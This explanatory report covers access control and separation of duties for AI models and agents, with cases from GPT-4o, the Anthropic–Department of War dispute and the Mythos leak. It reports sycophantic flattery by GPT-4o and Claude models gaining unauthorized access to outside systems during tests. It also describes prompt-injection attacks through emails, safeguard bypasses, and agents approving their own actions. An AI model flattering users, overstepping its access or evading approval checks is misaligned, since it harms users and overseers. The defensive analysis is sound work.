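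The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update on 24 and 25 April.

The model went on to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

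OpenAI had most of the steps of a controlled change in place, including tests, expert review, a trial on a few users and a working rollback. An audit log at xAI could have shown that an approval was missing, while one at OpenAI would have shown an approval and the evidence behind it. Authorization identifies who made a decision but does not establish that the decision was sound. A log can still help afterwards if it includes objections, since OpenAI's testers had noticed something that its measurements missed.

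OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial results look good. This will presumably delay some updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

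### Whether a developer may alter a customer's model

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o for everyone within days because it ran the servers. The same power is a risk for a business that builds on a hosted model, since the developer can change the model after the business has tested it. The business can ask for notice and for time on the old version, but if that version has a dangerous flaw, the delay keeps the flaw in use. A contract could let the developer withdraw a version at once but replace it only with the customer's approval. That would suit the bank better than an army in the middle of an operation, because the bank can do without its assistant for a day.

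In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, disputed control over a military model. The department used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and on 26 February Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

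The government's case began with a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. From outside the government, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology creates operational uncertainty.

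Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Its evidence, which the government did not rebut, appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see what users ask. The two limits existed only in the contract. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department uses it. On this evidence, the parties had already divided the change permission, with Anthropic proposing new versions and the department deciding whether to install them.

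In the commercial version of Claude, by contrast, Anthropic has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

The government changed its argument during the lawsuit, saying in later filings that live access was not the department's "true concern" and that the danger was an update Anthropic had secretly poisoned. This argument is more serious technically, because a configuration digest can confirm that the department is running the model it tested but can't reveal behaviour hidden in the weights that the tests failed to trigger. However, the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models. The remaining question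 was whether the department could trust Anthropic in particular.

The courts disagreed on that point. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the procurement law the department had invoked was aimed at covert sabotage, not at suppliers that openly insist on contract terms, and that the department had no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

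The department had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic challenged in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the designation. The same two judges upheld it on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they held the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk.

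Because the rulings concern different laws, Anthropic's victory in California does not remove the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

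## Authorizing and identifying the people who query a model

The bank decides in advance who may query its assistant, which model may answer and how often. A gateway, a program that sits in front of the model, applies those decisions to every request.

### From login to answer

Suppose Farid, who works in the call centre, asks the assistant about early repayment charges. The gateway takes six steps before the model receives his question:

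1. It finds his account, which the bank opened when he joined and will close when he leaves.
2. It checks his credential, the proof that the request comes from that account. Farid uses a security key. A program usually sends an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who holds a copy.
3. It looks up his access tier, a class of users who share the same safeguards and conditions.
4. It checks his entitlement, the list of model versions he may use.
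5. It compares his recent requests with a rate limit, the most he may send in a given time.
6. It records his identity, the time and the model's configuration digest, and passes the question on.

If Farid asks 200 questions a day, a daily limit of 500 won't affect him. A thief using his credential would need 200 days to collect 100,000 answers, perhaps to train an imitation of the model. With 100 accounts, the thief would need only two days, so a rate limit protects little unless accounts are hard to get.

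OpenAI grants these permissions one at a time for GPT-Rosalind, its family of biology research models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a company first proves its identity and describes its intended use. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator at the company accepts the terms and authorizes activation. The company then invites its scientists into an approved workspace, but membership alone doesn't let them use the model. On the enterprise plan, they also need a role with the Rosalind setting switched on. API access requires another approval.

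A scientist may hold several roles, and turning the model off in one does not cancel a permission that another grants. OpenAI tells administrators who want to remove someone's access to review every role the person holds, directly or through a group.

### What a query must not reach

Farid's question passes through programs with much wider permissions than his own. The retrieval program, for instance, can open every customer's file, so if it searches with its own permissions, Farid can ask about his neighbour's mortgage and get an answer. The program should therefore check Farid's permissions before it gives the model any document. Telling the model to keep the file secret is a weaker defence, because the file is already part of its input.

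People without an account can also pose a danger. In early 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an external email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI.

The same separation applies to old conversations. Farid can read his own, while an investigator handling a complaint gets temporary permission to read specific conversations from other users, and the log records which ones she opens.

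If the gateway accepts a replacement system prompt or new training examples along with a question, everyone who can query the model can also change it. System prompt changes and training examples therefore need a separate route and separate credentials. User ratings change a model more slowly, but when OpenAI used them to train GPT-4o, people who could only query the model collectively helped change its weights. The bank can still collect ratings, but a model trained on them needs the same approvals as any other new version.

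### Structured access and today's tiers

In 2019 OpenAI took a middle course between publishing GPT-2's weights and keeping them private. It released the model in stages and shared it with selected partners, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Shevlane's 2022 work on structured access generalized this approach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the origins of structured access, which it defines as controlled access through an interface that lets people do more with a model while protecting against misuse.

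Developers now use the interface to restrict some users more than others. Security work suits this approach because a skill that helps a defender fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most such work, while verified teams face fewer blocks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets terms for biologists' access.

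| Access | Who may apply | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (May 2026) | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis and testing repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber (May 2026 preview) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger checks | A more permissive model for authorized simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program (October 2026) | Security teams, in three tiers | Fewer blocks, with the most capable models in every tier |
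| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for biology |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | A specialised model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring than Research |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Newer models for frontier biology |

A higher access tier does not always offer a more capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. A stolen login to a permissive tier is therefore valuable even if the model is no more capable, and from June 2026 OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to protect their accounts against phishing. In August it launched another two-tier programme. The Daybreak Blue tier removes some safeguards and Daybreak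 Red gives access to specialised cyber models, according to Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

These programmes mostly sort users by organisation and purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed checking each answer as well. A classifier would assign the model's output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only if the user held the credential for that category. Everyday content would need no verification. For high-risk content, an outside verifier would check the user's work email and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. In borderline cases the model would still answer, but with extra logging.

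The proposal addresses a weakness of filters that check only the text. An attacker can split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones or invent a respectable reason for asking, while an institution's confirmation is harder to fake. But a credential only shows where someone works, so a malicious employee of a recognised laboratory would pass.

It is also uncertain how well the classifier would work. Wybitul suggests training a small module inside the model to hold the specialist knowledge, with a gate that opens and triggers the credential check whenever the model uses that knowledge. The underlying training method had shown promise in small models, but nobody had yet tested this design in a large one.

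### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working exploits. Anthropic withheld it from general release and offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the project included 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations.

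Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly got in partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's findings that the group still had access to the model and had not used it for cyberattacks.

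Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment, according to The Next Web. The claims about the contractor's role, the group's motives and its continued use of the model come from Bloomberg's reporting, not from Anthropic. The trade publication VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

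David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. With 100 people, the chance falls to 9.5%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

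Every vendor that holds credentials for a restricted model is part of its security boundary. Anthropic can check each login correctly and still admit an outsider using a contractor's valid access. The same problem exists outside AI laboratories. Hurel and colleagues cite an attack reported in August 2025, in which thieves used access tokens stolen from a supplier's chatbot to copy large amounts of the supplier's customers' data from Salesforce, a business software service.

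A developer can reduce this risk by giving each vendor employee a personal credential that expires and works only on approved devices, and by keeping the access records itself. It can also impose duties by contract. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they review access periodically, separate the duties of privileged staff and have a named person overseeing use of the programme. Customers must also report suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours. These terms help only if the customer answers accurately and notices the intruder.

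### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before release need more access than ordinary users. If they can use only the public product, its filters may hide what the model could do without them, and its rate limits may prevent them from running enough trials. Charnock and colleagues divide their needs into access to the model, information about it and time. Their three levels cover the first two:

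| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect the weights and internal calculations in full | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a launch that depends on the results |

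Time is often evaluators' scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues report that the independent evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model after newer ones appear, so that others can repeat the tests. An entitlement that specifies the configuration digest would ensure this.

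Hurel and colleagues use the same levels but separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. Some tests change the model by training it further, for example to find out whether a user could train the safeguards away. The developer can run these tests on a separate copy. If the production servers load only signed versions, the altered copy cannot reach customers.

The same report, from a project that Google supported, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. It lists seven security risks, some of them hypothetical. Two apply to any account: theft of an evaluator's credentials and access that stays active after the work ends. A third, accidental exposure, has a precedent in Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave approved researchers the model in February 2023.

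An interface that returns selected internal values without handing over the weights would prevent that kind of leak. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to each evaluator's task, and records of who connected and what they did. For the most sensitive material, the developer can provide a reading room on its own premises. These safeguards take staff time, which may be scarce just before a launch.

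Evaluators' own systems need checking too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. One partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet.

### Anonymity and shared accounts

Users cannot be anonymous to whoever verifies them, and a provider that also keeps their questions can learn about unpublished research or a company's weaknesses. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

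In September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Keeping no text protects privacy better, but the provider can't go back to a request that the monitoring missed. Alternatively, an outside verifier could check the user's identity and give the provider only a pseudonym. The provider would know what the user asked and the verifier would know the user's name, so they would have to cooperate to identify anyone. A user with unusual research interests might still be recognisable from the questions alone.

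When people share an account, the record may name the wrong person. OpenAI forbids Rosalind customers to share credentials or give outsiders access, but this rule is hard to enforce when two colleagues in one office use the same login. If the bank's software sends every employee's question with one API key, the model's provider sees a single customer. The bank must then keep its own record linking each request to Farid or a colleague, and to any AI agent that sent it on their behalf.

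### Legitimate users who are shut out

Verification tends to be easier for people who belong to an institution. Academic access to GPT-Rosalind, for example, is open only to laboratories at US universities. An independent researcher may have a good reason to ask a question but no employer to confirm it.

Classifier errors can also lead to credential checks on people who don't need them. Suppose users send a million requests a day under Wybitul's scheme, and 1% of them need specialist verification. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,500 requests correctly and 9,900 by mistake, so more than half of the credential checks would be for ordinary requests.

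On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone.

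The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the security expert Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of the research, also saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

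A gateway can apply a rule only if it has the user information that the rule depends on. If Anthropic had recorded everyone's nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans. But it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people in case such an order came, and foreign users would still have lost access.

### Who decides on the tiers

Access tiers give the provider considerable power over other people's work. OpenAI's biology terms allow it to suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A laboratory that has built its research around the model could lose access through a decision that nobody outside OpenAI reviews. Hurel and colleagues quote an earlier paper's warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

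Governments can use the same controls. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited its new Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, although the company said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. RUSI asks who sets such access tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. It contrasts the EU's published legal powers to examine models with a US executive order under which a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview.

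Separation of duties suggests a partial remedy, in which different people write the criteria, judge applications and hear appeals. Wybitul wants developers to publish the requirements so that users can obtain credentials in advance. OpenAI currently tells GPT-Rosalind applicants who have questions about a decision to check their decision notice and then contact customer support. An appeal panel could correct a mistaken refusal, but it could not have restored Fable 5 in June, because that decision was the government's to make.

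## Separating proposal, approval and execution inside an AI agent system

So far the bank's assistant has only answered questions. Suppose the bank now connects it to the letter archive, the payment system and staff email. It becomes an agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and other software carries them out using tools, such as a program that deletes files. Farid can spot a wrong answer before he acts on it, but he can notice a wrong deletion only after the file is gone.

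The gateway can confirm that Farid is allowed to use the agent, but it can't determine which actions the model will choose in response to his request. The bank therefore needs to check each action, and the model that proposes an action shouldn't also approve it.

### One deletion, four roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design with four roles. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate outside the model allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reads the record. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so it makes the same decision on the same proposal whichever model made it.

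Suppose Farid asks the agent to clear out old drafts from a customer's mortgage file:

1. The planner finds a draft offer letter and proposes to delete it. It fills in a form with the operation, the file's full path, the hash of its contents and Farid's identity.
2. The gate applies the bank's rules. Staff may delete drafts from their own cases, nobody may delete a signed contract, and a file under a legal hold needs a manager's consent. This is an ordinary draft from one of Farid's cases, so the gate signs an approval.
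3. The executor checks the approval, recomputes the file's hash and deletes the file. It alone holds a credential that the archive accepts for deletions.
4. The auditor later compares the proposals, approvals and deletions in the log. A deletion without an approval means that something bypassed the gate.

If the file had been under a legal hold, the gate would have sent the manager a request. In Jing's design, an unanswered request counts as a refusal when it expires.

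The form is easier for the gate to check than a command. A command language can express the same deletion in many ways, and a gate that reads commands has to recognise all of them. With a form, the gate only compares a few fields with its rules. If the planner could edit the rules, the gate or the log, it could approve its own actions, so all three must be out of its reach. Jing kept them outside the area where the agent could write.

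*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the placement of the gate as a compromise and recommends several layers of checks. A gate beside the model has the most information about the task, but other code may reach the tools without passing through it. The archive's own access check covers every deletion, but it often receives only the name of the calling program, not Farid's name or his request.

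### What the approval has to contain

If the gate simply answered "yes", the planner could attach that answer to a different action. The approval therefore has to be a signed statement about one action:

approval = Sign(H(action), policy version, expiry time, single-use number)

Sign is a signature made with a key that only the gate holds, and H(action) is the hash of the completed form.

| Field | In Farid's case | What it prevents |
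|---|---|---|
| Hash of the exact action | Covers the operation, the path, the hash of the draft and Farid's identity | Someone gets approval for the draft and then substitutes a signed contract |
| Policy version | The hash of the rules that the gate applied | The executor acts on an approval that predates stricter rules |
| Expiry time | Two minutes after signing | A forgotten approval deletes the draft next month, when Farid needs it again |
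| Single-use number | A number that the gate never repeats | Somebody restores the draft from a backup, and the agent deletes it again with the old approval |

The executor has to record which numbers it has used, and it should mark each number as used before it acts. If it crashes between the two steps, the draft is still there and the planner repeats its request. If it acted first, a crash could leave a valid approval for an action that has already happened. If the bank runs several executors, they need a shared list of used numbers.

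Hashing the exact action matters even more when the action is to run a script that the planner wrote. If the gate approves only a description, such as "tidy the drafts folder", someone can change the script before it runs. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which no party both writes a program and runs it. The approval identifies the program's exact bytes, and the component that runs the program cannot change it.

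Jing's first version had this weakness because it checked the description of an action but not the file. In a live test, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file. After the executor was made to recheck the file's bytes, none of the seven ran. In a larger set of 31 attacks on the approval process, the same change raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). A later version stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. Jing missed both flaws when reviewing the design and found them only by running the attacks.

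### Authority passed from user to sub-agent

An agent may divide a task among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes an assistant that has one agent summarise a financial report and another email the highlights. The log may record that one service called another, but nobody explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report.

Authority should shrink as it passes down such a chain. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole chain as a single composite principal. Its authority is the intersection of what each member may do:

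authority of the chain = user ∩ agent ∩ sub-agent

For example, Farid may read letters, delete drafts and email customers. The bank lets its agent read letters and delete drafts. The agent needs a list of old drafts, so it gives a sub-agent permission only to read. Reading is the only permission all three have. If the sub-agent proposes deleting a draft, the gate blocks it, even though Farid and the main agent could both delete that draft.

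The gate can apply this rule only if it receives the whole chain. The chain can be carried in a macaroon, a credential that lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. The main agent could add "read only" and "this customer's file" before passing it on. *L3M* enforces a related rule that an agent can grant authority to the sub-agents it creates but never to itself.

Ordinary access tokens are often too coarse for this. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. A token can also outlast its purpose, so an action that was proper at the start of a task may be improper later. Farid's permission should end when the drafts are gone, even if the token is valid until midnight.

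Without these limits, an agent can become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

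Neither the user nor the compiler had broken an access rule. The compiler had authority from its own licence and the user's, but no way to specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

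Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent system. A user asks the main agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email, from a stranger, contains a payment request, which the main agent passes to a finance sub-agent but omits the restriction that the task is read-only. Because the sub-agent's credential is valid, the payment system makes the payment. The payment system can identify the program that called it, but not the email that prompted the call.

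### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The invoice attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working on another person's task. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, counters it by splitting the work between a model that plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model that reads that text but has no tools. Willison had sketched the same division in 2023.

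Suppose Farid writes, "Pay the surveyor's latest invoice if it is under $500."

1. The planning model receives only that sentence and a list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the surveyor's latest email, extracts the amount and, if it is under $500, pays the surveyor's account on file.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and fetches the email.
3. The reading model returns the amount.
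4. The interpreter tags the amount as coming from an outside email. Before the payment, it checks whether the bank's policy lets a value with that tag set the sum to be paid.

If the email also says that the surveyor has a new bank account, the payment destination doesn't change, because the plan takes the account from the bank's records. A dishonest surveyor could still overstate the bill, up to the $500 limit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the interpreter sets the tags, so neither model can relabel a value. Tags have to follow the plan's choices as well as its data, because the choice between two messages can reveal a private fact.

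*Trident* (2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No attack on CaMeL succeeded. But on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 42% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Sonnet 4.5 when there were no attacks, against 83% and 87% for the undefended agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, so with that model CaMeL nearly halved the number of completed tasks for no measured gain in security. However, CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's own resistance, which could matter against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't include.

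The drawback was greater on a second test, in which most tasks, such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", left part of the plan to material the agent had to read. CaMeL completed 7% and 9% of those tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that a plan made before reading untrusted text cannot directly use what that text reveals. In almost half of the runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL's policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on outside data.

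*Trident* proposes a compromise in which one model plans, a second reads untrusted text and a third writes the rules. The planning model may ask questions about the text, but the answers must come from a fixed list, and each answer uses up part of a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Each success or failure message that an attacker could influence also uses one bit. If the budgets total B bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^B courses of action, with the model's random choices and the user's decisions held fixed.

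That bound is loose in practice. A run that used 24 bits, roughly the low end of typical use on the second test, would leave the attacker nearly 17 million possibilities. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the security came from the rules, the user's review and hiding the text. Under attack, the system completed 54% to 74% of the second set of tasks, depending on the model. Between 3% and 5% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

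*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the opposite division, in which the model that reads untrusted text also proposes actions, and a second component executes those that pass a gate. This lets the agent change its plan as it reads. But instructions hidden in the text can then shape the proposals, so the gate has to block every bad one.

### How much the gate and the sandbox each stopped

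Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran it on eight variants of the system, five of which appear below. The figures cover the 117 disguised actions that could have run.

| Variant | Harmful actions that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
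| Gate that reads commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a recheck of the file's bytes | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox produced the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, by stopping 27 of the 36 harmful actions that the rest of the design had let through. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a program can reach, however its commands are worded. Separating the roles therefore does not account for the whole improvement. Rechecking the file's bytes made no difference here because these attacks did not alter an approved action.

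Most of these results record what the system would have permitted, and the 7.7% relies on a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, where 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the simulation gave a rate of only 3.0% for those same 66 actions and predicted none of the five that took effect. Jing got better evidence that the sandbox matters by switching it off, which changed 45 of 88 actions from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

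The complete system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them. It allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent write to, so the operating system blocked the writes. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries should remove many of these refusals.

Jing also tested three models from different developers without a gate, instructing them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged 150 cases five times each and permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumed the agent would grant its own request. An attentive person answering those requests would have let fewer operations go ahead. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all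 five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates what models request from what a system carries out. When the approval for a protected action, such as a payment, was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the action in 52% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54%, while GPT-5.4 did so in under 1% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. A fixed check in the tool blocked all these requests because it is designed to reject every invalid approval. A bank with such a check therefore need not rely on its model to recognise a bad approval.

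### When agents approve one another

A person can't become the colleague whose signature they need, but Kovrr, a software vendor, objects that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Suppose the bank replaces its gate with a second agent that reviews the first one's proposals. If both run on the same model and read the same misleading email, they may make the same mistake. If the first agent can create the second or write its instructions, the log will list two agents even though only one made the decision.

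*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether adding an agent divides authority or copies it. The method finds the smallest groups of participants that can bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. If the new agent can delete the file alone, it has copied the existing authority. If the deletion now requires both agents, the new one has divided that authority.

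They applied this test to 599 outcomes in three coding agents. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask the user for approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed both the agent and the user. Sub-agents inherited the main agent's permissions, so creating more of them added no checks. With full access, the agent could bring about all 599 outcomes alone. Google's Gemini CLI has an optional model reviewer, which raised the average number of participants needed from 1.9 to 2.8 in the default mode. But the method counts any reviewer as a separate participant, even one that reviews poorly or closely resembles the agent it reviews.

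A person can approve the actions instead. This makes approval independent of the agents if they can't imitate the person or control what the approval screen shows. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, by August 2026 a classifier rather than the user was checking each tool call by default on most of the company's subscription plans. This reduces interruptions, but software is again reviewing the actions.

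The *Trident* tests show that reviewing an agent's requests can be dull. Only 6% to 9% of approval requests on the second set of tasks showed the attacker's action, so the user would see at least ten harmless requests for each harmful one. Every run included an attacker. Attacks are rarer in ordinary use, so a reviewer might approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of the harmful requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded, but nobody measured how often real users make that mistake. The bank would do best to save its staff's attention for actions that it can't undo, and to show them the exact action rather than the agent's summary.

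Distinct credentials make it harder for an agent to supply its own second signature. Zhu and colleagues measure this protection by the smallest number of independent signers that an attacker must control to get a false claim approved. That number is one if any single signer can approve a claim, and two if the rule requires two of three. As with the bank's release approvers, the number is accurate only if different parties control the keys. The gate should also reject an approval from any agent that the proposer created.

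Even properly separated signatures don't guarantee that a claim is true. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, using only Llama, the system carried out every false request once the attacker controlled enough signers. If two signers attest that a manager approved an expense, the payment tool can check their signatures, but it would have to check the expense records itself to confirm the approval.

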